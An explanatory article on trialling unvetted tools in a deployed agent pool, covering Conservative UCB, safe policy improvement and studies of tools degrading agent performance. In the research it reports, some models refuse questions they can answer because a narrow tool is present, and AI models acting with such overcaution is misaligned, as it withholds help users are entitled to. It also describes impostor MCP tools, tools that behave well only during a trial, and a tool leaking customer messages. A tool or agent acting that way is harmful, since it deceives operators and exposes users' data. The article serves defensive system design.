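# Adding unvetted tools to a deployed agent pool without losing existing performance: conservative exploration and safe policy improvement

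## Adding a tool to a working system: the problem and the basic concepts

Many deployed AI systems choose one of several tools, language models or agents to handle each incoming task. These options form the agent pool, and the component that chooses among them is the router. In customer service, for instance, a router agent may pass a query to a specialist agent, which then handles it alone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes these one-way hand-offs in some customer-facing systems that companies were running in mid-2026.

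Agent pools change over time. *OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a router for language models built on the expectation that operators will add, remove and update models between operating periods. An operator who adds a model or tool to a working system usually does not know how well it will do on the operator's own tasks. Two lines of research address this problem. Conservative exploration tries new options in live operation while keeping performance above a set fraction of what the existing system achieves. Safe policy improvement uses only past records to look for a better way of choosing among options, with a guarantee that the result is at most slightly worse than the old way.

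Adding a tool is difficult because the system records only how the pool member chosen by the router did on a task, not how the others would have done. The performance of an untried tool therefore stays unknown until the router sends it some tasks, and if the tool is bad, those tasks get worse results. Tests before launch help, but only as far as the test tasks resemble the live ones.

### A running example

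A company runs a support system that resolves 80% of its tasks. Nine in ten tasks are account questions and one in ten is a refund. The reward is the score a completed task receives, here 1 if the system resolves it and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is μ0 = 0.80. The baseline is the system's current way of choosing tools and the average reward of 0.80 it yields.

The baseline resolves 800 of 1,000 tasks on average, a success rate of μ0 = 0.80. The operator tolerates a relative loss of 5%, written α = 0.05. The floor, the performance the operator must keep, is therefore (1 − α)μ0 = 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, or 760 tasks out of 1,000. A supplier then offers a new tool, the candidate, which might resolve 90% of the tasks or 40%.

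Rewards in practice are more complicated. Bao and colleagues start from a quality score and subtract weighted terms for price, delay and failures such as malformed output. The quality score can come from an automatic check, a second model acting as judge, or the users. A combined score like this can stay above its floor while quality drops, provided the new model is cheap enough. An average can also hide failure in one category. Refunds carry a tenth of the weight in the example, so even a complete failure on refunds lowers the average by at most 0.10.

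### Feedback from the chosen tool only

The mathematical model of this situation is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payoffs. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, in which an algorithm picks one option (an "arm") in each round and observes only that arm's reward. The algorithm has to divide its rounds between exploration, which means trying arms to learn about them, and exploitation, which means using the arm that looks best so far.

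An algorithm that only exploits can settle permanently on the worse option. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives an example with two options. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. A greedy algorithm tries each once and from then on uses whichever has the higher average. With probability 1/4, the better option gives 0 on its only trial, and the algorithm never tries it again. A support system that dropped every candidate after one failed task could lose a good one in the same way.

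Regret measures such mistakes as the reward lost by not having used the best available option from the start. If the candidate in the running example resolves 90% of tasks and the operator never tries it, regret grows by 0.10 per task, or 1,000 fewer resolved tasks in every 10,000. Refusing all new tools therefore meets the performance floor but may still cause high regret. If the candidate resolves 40%, each task sent to it adds 0.40 to regret on average.

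The algorithms use confidence bounds to decide when they have enough evidence. These are upper and lower limits that hold for an unknown average with a stated probability. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the observed average of n independent trials is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose the candidate resolves 80 of its first 100 tasks. At δ = 0.05, the bounds on its true rate are about 0.66 and 0.94, which are too wide to show whether it meets the floor of 0.76. Narrowing the margin to 0.04, the distance between the baseline and the floor, takes about 1,150 tasks. The formula holds only for a single check after a number of trials fixed in advance, so an algorithm that checks after every task needs wider bounds.

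The best-known bandit algorithm, Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), always uses the option whose upper bound is highest. An option with little data has a high upper bound, so the algorithm tries it, and the bound comes down if the results are poor. Foster and Rakhlin prove that UCB's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so the average loss per task shrinks towards zero in the long run. This guarantee does not prevent heavy losses early on. If the baseline is known to resolve 80% of tasks and the candidate resolves only 40%, UCB with Foster and Rakhlin's bounds, set for 10,000 tasks and a 5% error probability, would give the candidate roughly the first 285 tasks before its upper bound fell below 80%. About 114 customers would go without an answer that the old system would have given them.

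Learning only from the chosen option's reward is also slow. Bao and colleagues trained four bandit routers over the same ten models, showing each router only the reward of the model it picked. On a public routing benchmark, the four scored between 69.8 and 70.7 out of 100, about the same as sending every query to the single best model (70.3). Routers fitted to the rewards of all ten models on every query scored 73.5 and 74.1, but they also had the advantage of learning from the benchmark's own queries.

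### Policies and logs

A router follows a policy, a rule that chooses a tool based on what is known about a task, such as whether it is a refund or an account question. The policy may be random. It might send a random 5% of account questions to one tool and the rest to another. Most operators also have logged data, which records past tasks, the tools chosen for them and the rewards observed. The policy that made those choices is called the behaviour policy. It may be a few lines of code or a series of manual settings that nobody wrote down.

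The behaviour policy affects what can be learned from a log. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) describe a router that sends harder queries to a larger model. The larger model then has the worse average in the log, so someone relying on a naive comparison would retire it, even though it might beat the smaller model on any given query. To correct for this, the log must contain whatever determined the router's choice. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough.

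A log also has to cover the choices under evaluation. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) calls this condition overlap, and it requires the behaviour policy to have had some chance of making every choice that the new policy would make. The log's support is the set of situations and tools that occur often enough for evaluation. A new tool appears in no past record, so it lies outside the support, and a log of any size holds no direct evidence about the tool until someone runs it on some tasks.

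The baseline figure comes from the same log. If the operator calculated 0.80 from 1,000 logged tasks, the 95% margin from Hoeffding's inequality is ±0.043, which is more than the entire loss the operator will accept. With 10,000 tasks it is ±0.014, which puts the true floor between about 0.75 and 0.77. Both margins assume that future traffic resembles past traffic. The central question for anyone using these methods on a real system is how much a guarantee is worth when its baseline is an estimate.

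### The company that cannot lose a tenth of its revenue

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gave the work on conservative exploration its present form. It opens with a fictional company, Zonlex, that earns a little money from each click on its website. Its engineers have spent years refining the landing page. The manager suspects that other designs would earn considerably more and wants a bandit algorithm to find them, but Zonlex needs cash for its daily operations and cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue "at any given point in time". Standard algorithms experiment heavily at the start, when the company has nothing in reserve.

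One usual approach is to run an A/B test, which shows the new version to a random share of visitors, on 10% of Zonlex's traffic. But when two designs differ only slightly, the test can take very long to find the better one, and stopping early gives up part of the possible gain. Another approach is to show the old page until it has earned enough that no later failure could break the limit over Zonlex's five-year plan, and only then begin to experiment. Tor Lattimore had already designed algorithms that discourage experiments in favour of the default option, but they could not guarantee that the limit would hold at every moment.

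Wu and colleagues defined the problem by that stricter requirement and proposed an algorithm, Conservative UCB, that uses the default whenever an experiment might break the limit. They first assumed that the company knows what its default earns, which they thought reasonable for an option in long use, and later treated the case where the company has to learn this.

### Three different promises

"The new tool will not make things worse" can mean at least three things, and a method that satisfies one of them may not satisfy the others.

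Zonlex needs a promise that, after every task, the total expected reward so far will be at least 1 − α times what the baseline would have earned over the same tasks. In the running example, this floor is 0.76 per task. Expected reward is calculated from the success rates of the tools the router used, because if the promise depended on actual outcomes, one unlucky failure on the first task would break it. Reward above the floor accumulates as a budget that the system may use. After 1,000 tasks handled the old way, the budget is 800 − 760 = 40. The router could then send 52 tasks in a row to a tool that resolves none of them, and the total would still be just above the floor.

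This is acceptable for a company worried about cash but not for a patient among the 52, and clinical trials are the standard argument for a stricter guarantee that applies to every decision. Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, require each choice to have an expected reward above a threshold with probability at least 1 − δ. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, set the threshold at 1 − α times the expected reward of the baseline's choice in that round. All 52 decisions would violate it. Khezeli and Bitar show that the stricter guarantee implies the one about the total, provided the error probabilities of the individual decisions add up to no more than the error probability allowed for the whole run. If each decision instead has the same error probability, the number of violations grows with the length of the run.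 *Probably Anytime-Safe Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2023) puts it at roughly δ times the number of rounds, which for δ = 0.01 and 10,000 tasks would be 100 decisions below the threshold.

A per-decision guarantee is also hard to meet for an unknown tool, because the guarantee already applies to the tool's first use. Khezeli and Bitar, and later Moradipari and colleagues, avoid this problem by working with a continuous range of options, such as mixtures of several treatments, so the algorithm can deviate only slightly from the baseline. A support system choosing between two tools for a single task has no intermediate options.

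The third promise concerns a policy computed offline, before deployment. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) use a fixed dataset to look for a policy whose expected performance is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than a margin ζ below the baseline's. They target settings where a bad update stays in force for a long time, such as systems that run on many devices and are slow to patch, or treatments whose results take years to appear. With ζ = 0.04, the new policy in the running example would average at least 0.76, the same number as the floor. But the guarantee covers only the finished policy's average. It doesn't account for performance lost while collecting the data, and it allows individual decisions to be poor.

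A method can keep this promise without ever using a new tool. Where the data are thin, the method of Laroche and colleagues copies the baseline's probability of making a choice. For a tool the baseline has never used, that probability is zero, so the method would be safe but would never pick the tool.

### What "unvetted" adds

In the textbook problem, the only unknown about the new arm is its average reward. A tool from outside has other unknowns, including who made it. Reid and colleagues point out that companies without technical expertise can now buy agents as a service, which raises questions of supplier risk. Many tools don't even come with a contract. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to external tools, and anyone can publish a tool for it. The maintainers of the MCP Registry, the official directory, say in its *moderation policy* that users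 should "assume minimal-to-no moderation". They remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers.

Agents commonly select tools from such directories by reading the publishers' descriptions. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies impostors that copy a trusted tool's description but behave differently. A router that relies on descriptions then does about as well as choosing at random, so with eight impostors it finds the right tool about one time in nine.

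Tools can also change after admission. Chen and colleagues re-tested 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers eleven times over eleven weeks, and 7 of the tools stopped matching their recorded responses even though their version numbers hadn't changed. The basic bandit model assumes that each arm's rewards come from one fixed distribution. If the tool behind an arm changes, the quality estimate from its 1,150 trial tasks no longer applies. A malicious supplier could exploit this by making a tool behave well only during the trial.

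Finally, a floor protects only what the reward measures. A tool could earn a high average reward by resolving every account question correctly while passing customers' messages to a third party. Chen and colleagues saw a milder form of this in an experiment with a tool-using agent. Altered tools corrupted 15 of 16 tasks, and checking the tools' behaviour cut that to 9, but the agent's task success rate was the same with and without the check.

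## How a new tool can spoil tasks the system already handled

A new tool can worsen performance on tasks the system already handled, even if the tool works as its supplier describes and the system never calls it on those tasks. In most language-model agents, the software around the model writes each tool's name, description and parameters into the context, the text the model reads before it answers. Adding a tool therefore changes the model's input on every task, including unrelated ones.

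Suppose the support company from the running example adds a refund tool to one support agent's context. Before the change, the agent resolves 62% of refunds and 82% of account questions, which gives the usual 80% overall. The tool raises the refund resolution rate to 92%. If it also lowers the rate for account questions to 74%, the overall rate falls to 75.8%, just below the floor. An operator who checked only refunds would see a 30-point gain. Because account questions are nine times as common, each point lost on them cancels nine points gained on refunds.

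### Answers lost to a tool the model does not need

*When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) measured this side effect with 500 pairs of questions in ten subjects, with one tool per subject. The first question in each pair needs the tool. For a weather lookup, it might ask for the current weather in Paris. The second question is on the same subject, but the tool cannot answer it and the model should know the answer. It might ask which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. Six models answered the second question without the tool and then with it available, with no instruction to use or avoid it.

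With the tool available, the models' accuracy on these questions fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. It could identify an anemometer without the tool, but with the weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 94.8% to 38.0% and called the unneeded tool in 76% of trials, so misuse explains more of its failures. GPT-OSS 20B fell by about one percentage point, and Grok 4.1 Fast did not decline.

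The losses were largest when the tool did something close to what the question required, for example when the model had a tool for definite integrals and the question asked for an indefinite one. Paturi and colleagues think some models treat a narrow tool as a limit on what they may answer.

They then added four sentences to the system prompt, telling the model that tools are optional, that they do not limit its general knowledge, and that it should answer directly when the tool does not fit. The average over the six models rose to 88.0%, still ten points below the result without a tool. Llama gained 45.6 points and Flash-Lite 41.0.

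The instruction made some models worse on the questions that do need the tool. GPT-OSS 20B called the tool on 72.4% of them instead of 94.4%, and its correct answers fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 95.4% to 86.8%. Llama rose from 35.0% to 87.2%, so an operator has to test the instruction on the model in use. The experiment covered one tool at a time, ran each question once per condition and included none of the leading models of late 2026. A drop of 35 points is too large to be noise, but the effect varies so much between models that the average is a poor guide to any other model.

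### Tool results that replace better knowledge

Some agents call a tool they don't need and trust its output over what they already knew. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, gave the small model Qwen3-8B web search, code execution and a file reader. Its score rose from 4.8% to 15.2% on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, and from 4.0% to 10.5% on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. But it fell from 44.9% to 39.9% on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. Żywot and colleagues attribute the fall to retrieved text overriding correct knowledge. The larger Qwen3-32B also did worse on GPQA, losing 6.5 points, but only one point when it reasoned step by step first.

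Stronger models have the problem too. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that tools lowered Gemini 3's score by 11.49% on simple questions it could answer without them. The same tools can therefore improve results on some of an operator's requests and worsen them on others, so the overall effect depends on the mix of requests.

### The cost of the calling format

To use a tool, a model has to write a request in a fixed format, wait for the reply and work the reply into its answer. Each step can go wrong. *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) separates these sources of error by testing a model under four conditions on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with related but irrelevant text added. The model first reasoned without tools, then worked in the tool-calling format with no tool, then called a dummy tool that returned nothing useful, and finally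 had a working calculator.

| Model | Reasoning alone | Format only | Dummy tool | Working calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85.4% | 84.8% | 30.6% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.4% | 78.6% | 50.9% | 75.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.7% | 86.8% | 48.8% | 76.6% |

The working calculator recovered 21 to 28 points, but every model still scored 14 to 33 points lower than it did without tools. The added text did not cause this gap, because the gap was still 16 to 40 points on the original problems. The models could solve about 90% to 95% of the recovered problems by reasoning alone, so the calculator added little.

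Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the calling procedure. That may overstate the procedure's share, since a useless reply from a dummy tool can also mislead a model. The size of the total loss depends on the task. On HotpotQA, where the answer requires facts from several texts, the same models lost only 0.6 to 2.5 points.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a small classifier that can send the model back for another step before it gives its final answer. The classifier and a reflection step after each calculation together closed three quarters of the gap for Qwen3-4B but only 5% for GPT-4.1-mini.

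### Crowding in large tool libraries

Systems with hundreds of tools often show the model only a few at a time. They convert the task and every tool description into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and show the model the tools whose vectors are closest to the task's. A new tool with a similar description can take the right tool's place on this short list. If both are on the list, the model has to tell them apart, which is hard when, for example, they are two gas-law calculators that differ only in the inputs they expect.

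In *Beyond Static Tools*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested libraries of 100, 250 and 500 scientific tools with a system that retrieves three tools per search. They used three models, four subjects and two search methods, one using the whole question and the other searching separately for each sub-question. Going from 100 to 500 tools lowered accuracy in 18 of the 24 comparisons and raised it in 6. The average loss was about two points. The largest drop was for Qwen2.5-7B on materials science, from 35.8% to 24.0% when it searched with the whole question. Having 500 tools still beat having none in 23 of the 24 comparisons. Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to crowding, but they did not measure how often the right tool dropped out of the search results. Their models, which include GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, are also several generations old.

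Newer models handle long lists of tools better. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents 47 tasks in simulated applications for messaging, shopping, travel and similar purposes, with more than 300 tools in all. As the number of irrelevant tools increased from zero to the full set, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did markedly worse, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 mostly maintained their performance.

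In these tasks, hiding tools did more harm than showing them, so shortening the tool list doesn't always prevent interference. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 55.3% of tasks when given every tool, but on only 27.7% when given the 60 most similar ones. When it could run its own searches during the task, it succeeded on 36.9%. Li and colleagues suspect that similarity search misses tools for preparatory steps that the request doesn't mention, such as looking up a recipient's ID before sending a message.

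The harm from irrelevant tools also depends on how the agent plans. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found that irrelevant tools cut accuracy by 22.0% for GPT-5 and 12.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the model had to write its whole plan at once. When the models planned one step at a time, accuracy fell by 0.9% to 6.7%, probably because an early mistake no longer carried through the rest of the plan.

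### Small average effects and clear gains

For the strongest agents of autumn 2026, the average harm looks small. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, had agents write programs that predict the condition of machines such as bearings, batteries and engines. The score, from 0 to 100, is the share of a simple reference model's error that the program removes. They tested seven toolkits in fifteen agent-toolkit combinations, comparing each with the same agent without the toolkit. The score was 0.7 points lower with a toolkit on average, falling in ten combinations and rising in five.

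Only one of the fifteen changes had a 95% interval that excluded zero. GPT-6 Astra lost 4.8 points (95% interval −9.2 to −0.6) with tsfresh, a library that computes standard features from time series. That loss could be chance, because at least one of fifteen independent intervals would exclude zero about half the time even if no toolkit had any effect. The other fourteen results don't establish safety, because most of their intervals include losses of four points or more. An operator who can tolerate only a small loss could not approve a particular toolkit on this evidence.

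A new tool helps most clearly when it adds an ability the system lacked. In *ToolAnchor*, Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave three image tools to an agent trained for text research. Its success on visual search questions rose from 7.5% to 16.6%. On two older benchmarks, it fell from 70.9% to 70.3% and from 43.4% to 42.5%, or about one question in 165 and two in 200. This is close to what an operator hopes for, although the figures without the image tools come from earlier publications, not a matched run. The agent also made little use of its new tools. On a sample of the visual tasks, it averaged 24 web searches per task but called two of the three image tools less than once each. A good tool can therefore look worse in a trial than it is, because the agent keeps relying on its old tools.

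### What developers have done about it

GitHub cut the standard tools of its coding assistant, Copilot, to a core of 13 and built a system that routes the model to the rest. Dicki (2025), in *GitHub Copilot Enhances Efficiency by Streamlining Tool Usage*, reports that there were originally 40 and that task success rose by 2 to 5 percentage points. Visual Studio Code's *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (2026) explains that, for many tools, the model now sees only a name and short description at first and loads the full definition when it searches for the tool. This saves space in the context, but a new tool's description is still included in every task.

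Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools* describes an internal agent that answers questions about company data. Its developers replaced a set of specialised tools with a single tool that runs arbitrary shell commands, and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%. The new tool can do almost anything with the files it can reach, so the gain may come as much from the new design as from having fewer tools.

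A replacement tool can also fail because the surrounding instructions suit the old one. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes replacing the reviewer's purpose-built tools with shared command-line tools. Reviews got worse until the developers changed the workflow around the new tools.

These are companies' accounts of their own products, but a controlled experiment also found that a component's value depends on which other components are present. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components on HotpotQA with the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Over ten repetitions, tool use alone scored 0.233 and all five components together scored 0.177, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the correct answer.

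### Why the default is no longer the baseline

Let μ(a | M) be the average reward of option a when the tools in the set M are in the context. The basic bandit model assumes that μ(a | M) does not depend on M, but the experiments above contradict this for tools that share a context. If M is the old set and c the candidate, the baseline is μ(old | M) = 0.80. Once c is in the context, the old option's average reward becomes μ(old | M ∪ {c}), which may be lower.

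This makes a conservative algorithm's budget inaccurate. In the running example, Conservative UCB adds 0.80 − 0.76 = 0.04 to its budget each time it falls back on the default. If the candidate's presence has lowered the default's success rate to 0.74, then after 1,000 default tasks the algorithm's budget is 40, but the true balance is 740 − 760 = −20. Falling back on the default more often makes the deficit larger.

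Estimating the default's performance from live results would not fix this. The algorithm would measure a rate of 0.74 and set the floor at 0.95 × 0.74 = 0.703. It could then always meet that floor, but the new tool would already have lowered the baseline used to set it.

### Whole configurations as the options

The remedy is to let the algorithm choose between complete configurations instead of individual tools. A configuration includes the model version, the instructions, the tool list with its descriptions and any search index. One option is an unchanged copy of the old configuration, and the other adds the candidate tool to it. The router assigns each task to one of them before any tool descriptions reach a model, so a task sent to the old copy runs as if the candidate did not exist. If the candidate spoils account questions without being called, those failures count against the new configuration.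 Running both on the same test tasks can also reveal tasks that the old one solves and the new one fails.

Some systems already have this separation. When a router chooses among language models that each answer alone, adding a model leaves the others' answers unchanged. But if the router is a language model that reads descriptions of the pool, a new entry may change where it sends old tasks. The router is then part of the configuration, so it needs an untouched copy too.

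The old and new configurations must not affect each other through shared data. If the refund tool writes wrong entries into customer accounts, the old configuration will later read them and perform worse. During a trial, the operator has to keep such changes separate or be able to undo them. Also, if a supplier updates the model behind the old configuration, it no longer matches the original system.

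The main difficulty is the number of configurations. With k optional tools there are 2^k, so five tools give 32 and ten give 1,024. Testing 32 configurations would take nearly 37,000 tasks, at the roughly 1,150 tasks each needed earlier to narrow the margin to 0.04. Adding one tool at a time to the last accepted configuration requires testing only one new configuration per tool, but it can miss tools that help only in combination.

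Admitting tools one at a time also lets small losses build up if each new configuration becomes the next baseline. Five successive changes that each lose the permitted 5% of the baseline's success rate would take that rate from 80% to about 62%. To prevent this, the operator has to keep the floor at 95% of the original configuration's rate, or 76%, however many changes follow.

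## Trying a new tool within a loss budget

Once the operator has set up the old and new configurations as separate options and fixed the floor at 0.76, the router can use Conservative UCB, an algorithm by Wu and colleagues, to decide which tasks go to the new one. The algorithm allows a trial only if the budget would stay at or above zero even under the worst performance consistent with the evidence so far.

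The basic version assumes that the operator knows the old configuration's exact success rate, and that each option's success rate is constant over time and across tasks.

### The algorithm step by step

Option 0 is the default, here the old configuration, and options 1 to K are the candidates. Let I_s be the option that handles task s, and μ(I_s) its average reward. The constraint is that for every t,

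μ(I_1) + … + μ(I_t) ≥ (1 − α)μ0t.

The budget Z_t is the left side minus the right side. Each use of the default raises it by αμ0. The router cannot calculate Z_t, because it doesn't know the candidates' averages, so it works with a lower bound. On each task t it does the following:

1. It computes confidence bounds for every candidate. After s trials these are the observed average plus and minus √(ψ(s)/s), and a lower bound below 0 counts as 0. An untried candidate has a lower bound of 0 and no upper limit. Both bounds of the default equal μ0.
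2. It picks the option with the highest upper bound, as ordinary UCB would. Call this option J_t.
3. It computes the lowest plausible budget if J_t handled the task: ξ_t = λ(I_1) + … + λ(I_{t−1}) + λ(J_t) − (1 − α)μ0t, where λ is an option's current lower bound.
4. If ξ_t is at least 0, it uses J_t. Otherwise it uses the default.

Wu and colleagues suggest ψ(s) = 2 ln(Ks³/δ). The s³ factor widens the bounds enough that, with probability about 1 − δ, they hold after every trial in the run. While they hold, the true budget is at least ξ_t, so the total stays above the floor however bad the candidates are.

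Step 3 also revalues earlier trials, so a trial that counted as 0 when it took place counts for more once later results have raised the candidate's lower bound.

### The support company's trial

An untried tool might resolve nothing, in which case a trial would reduce the budget by 0.76, while each default task adds only 0.04. The router can run its first trial on task 20, after 19 default tasks have built up enough budget. As long as the tool's lower bound remains at zero, one task in twenty can be a trial.

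How long this phase lasts depends on the width of the bounds. The formula for ψ allows for noisier rewards than a score of 0 or 1 can produce. For scores between 0 and 1, a quarter of ψ is enough, and the figures below use that value with K = 1 and δ = 0.05. If the tool resolves 90% of its tasks and the observed rate stays close to that, the trials come as follows:

| Trial of the new tool | Tool's lower bound before the trial | Task number |
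|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 20 |
| 5th | 0 | 100 |
| 10th | 0.17 | about 160 |
| 20th | 0.34 | about 230 |
| 50th | 0.51 | about 360 |
| 100th | 0.61 | about 480 |

The lower bound rises above zero after five trials, at task 100, and trials then become more frequent. From about task 550, the new tool handles every task. By then the default has handled about 400 tasks, so the company has resolved about 40 fewer tasks than if it had used the new tool from the start.

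At that point the tool's lower bound is only about 0.66, still under the floor. The router can nevertheless stop using the default, because each new result also raises the value credited to all the earlier trials. After m trials, the tool could have used at most roughly √(ψm) − 0.14m of the budget, where 0.14 is the tool's true margin over the floor. This amount rises to a maximum of about ψ/(4 × 0.14) and then shrinks, so the default is no longer needed once it has covered that maximum.

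A tool that resolves only 40% of tasks never gets past the phase of one trial in twenty. Its upper bound drops below 0.80 after 46 trials, on task 920, and the router stops using it. By then the company has lost about 18 resolved tasks out of an expected 736, or 2.5%. Ordinary UCB with the same bounds would also need 46 trials, but it would run them on the first 46 tasks and resolve an expected 18, against a floor of 35. The conservative rule loses the same number of tasks but spreads the trials out, so the old configuration resolves enough tasks in between to keep the expected total above the floor.

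The floor gives less protection against a tool that is only slightly worse than the default. A tool with a 78% success rate is above the floor, and showing that it is worse than the default's 80% takes about 44,000 trials. Over those trials, the company would lose nearly 900 resolved tasks without violating the constraint.

Three settings have a large effect on these figures:

- With Wu and colleagues' full ψ, the 90% tool's lower bound would stay at zero until about task 680, and the default would have to handle about 2,000 tasks instead of 400.
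- With a tolerated loss of 1% instead of 5%, the first trial would come on task 100, and only one task in a hundred could be a trial at first.
- Ten candidates would share one budget, so each would start with about one task in 200.

### What the floor costs

Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB satisfies the constraint after every task and has regret of order

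√(nKL) + KL/(αμ0).

Here n is the number of tasks, K is the number of candidates, and L = ψ(n), which grows only logarithmically with n. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB. The second is the regret added by enforcing the floor. Its denominator is the amount that one default task adds to the budget, 0.04 in the example, so halving the tolerated loss doubles this term.

The extra regret from staying within the loss budget is additive and hardly grows with the length of the run, so the average per task shrinks towards zero. Wu and colleagues compare this with a simpler method, BudgetFirst. It uses only the default until it has built up enough budget to cover UCB's worst-case regret for the entire run, then switches to UCB. Suppose UCB's regret after t tasks is at most 2√t, or 200 for a run of 10,000 tasks. Building up a budget of 200 at 0.04 per task takes 5,000 default tasks, half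 of the run. A run four times as long would need twice the budget. BudgetFirst therefore multiplies UCB's regret bound by a factor of order 1/(αμ0), which is 25 here.

Much of this saving is unnecessary, as Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, showed. UCB's losses come mostly at the start, and once it favours a good option it earns more than the floor requires. Let Δ0 be the gap between the best option and the default. The largest shortfall that the savings must cover is then the maximum over t of

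2√t − (Δ0 + αμ0)t.

For the 90% tool, Δ0 is 0.10. The maximum is about 7, reached after 51 tasks of UCB. About 180 default tasks are enough to cover it, however long the run, so saving up first can also add only a constant loss. Yang and colleagues call this method Budget-Exploration.

The operator has to know Δ0, but it depends on the untested tool's quality. If the operator assumes a gap of 0.10 and the tool turns out to be bad, the shortfall could reach 25 with only 7 in reserve. The safe choice is to set Δ0 to zero, which lengthens the saving period to 625 default tasks. Conservative UCB avoids this guess because it adjusts to results as they come in.

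Yang and colleagues also give a general method that doesn't need the gap, called Lower Confidence Bound for Conservative Exploration (LCBCE). It works with any learning algorithm that can put a lower bound on the value of its own choices. The algorithm may act freely whenever the budget earned by the default covers the possible shortfall of those choices, including the next one. Combined with UCB, this is close to Conservative UCB, but the analysis is sharper. Up to logarithmic factors, the price of the floor becomes

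AΔ0/(αμ0(αμ0 + Δ0)),

where A is the number of options. This price falls to zero as the default approaches the best option, since a default task then costs nothing. In the running example with a tool that resolves 82%, the default would have to handle about 1,220 tasks, three times as many as with the 90% tool. But each of them costs only 0.02, so the regret from default tasks is about 24 resolved tasks instead of 40.

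### Why no algorithm avoids the cost

The router learns nothing about the candidates when it uses the default, but trying a candidate may use up the loss budget, and at the start only the default can add to that budget. Wu and colleagues derive from this conflict a lower bound on regret for every algorithm that satisfies the floor.

Their proof compares two situations. In one, every candidate is worse than the default by a small amount d. In the other, one candidate is better by d and the rest are worse. An algorithm needs at least about 1/(4d²) trials of each candidate to tell these situations apart. If all K candidates are worse, the trials lose K/(4d) in total. The floor permits a loss of αμ0n over n tasks, so the trials would use up the whole allowance when d is K/(4αμ0n). An algorithm that stays above the floor cannot test that much, so it will miss the better candidate when there is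 one. Losing d on each of n tasks adds up to K/(4αμ0).

For some set of success rates, regret must be at least the larger of K/(51.5αμ0) and √(Kn/51.5). Apart from logarithmic factors, this matches the upper bound for Conservative UCB. The bound gives little indication of how much regret to expect in a particular case. With the example's values and 10,000 tasks, K/(51.5αμ0) is half a resolved task and √(Kn/51.5) is about 14. The constraint raises this minimum only if the tolerated loss is below about 0.17%. The proof does establish how regret scales when the floor is very strict or there are many candidates.

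The lower bound applies even if the total has to be above the floor only at the end of the run, so dropping the requirement earlier in the run doesn't improve the order of the worst-case regret. Simulations show that it can help a good deal in ordinary cases.

### Caution in simulations

Wu and colleagues simulated a default with an average reward of 0.5 and four alternatives, one with 0.6 and three with 0.4. They averaged results over about 4,000 runs for each setting. One experiment varied the tolerated loss over runs of 10,000 tasks, and the other varied the length of the run with the tolerated loss fixed at 10%.

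Under a strict floor, Conservative UCB had higher regret per task than UCB, but the two were close in long runs. Lattimore's Unbalanced MOSS algorithm had very low regret because it was free to experiment early, but it broke the constraint in the early rounds. These results agree with the theory, though they cover only one small problem in which the default was the second-best option.

In a wider set of tests, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) found in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* that Conservative UCB is often far more cautious than the floor requires. An idealised version that knows the true budget had almost the same regret as unconstrained UCB. The floor itself therefore added little regret in their simulation, and most of the extra regret came from uncertainty about how much budget was left.

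Garcelon and colleagues mainly address this by estimating the budget more tightly. Conservative UCB makes a separate allowance for luck for each candidate and adds these allowances up, as if all the candidates had been lucky at once. Garcelon and colleagues instead take the total reward the candidates have earned and subtract one allowance for luck in the whole sum. Suppose ten tools have each resolved 90 of 100 tasks. With the narrower ψ used above and δ = 0.05, the separate allowances add up to about 309 resolved tasks, while the single allowance is about 107. With only one candidate, the new method's allowance is slightly larger, at 35 tasks compared with 29.

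When the most promising option is too risky, Conservative UCB goes straight back to the default. The revised algorithm first looks for other candidates that pass the safety check, and uses the one with the highest upper bound if that bound is above the default's reward, so the task still yields information. This change too helps only when there are several candidates.

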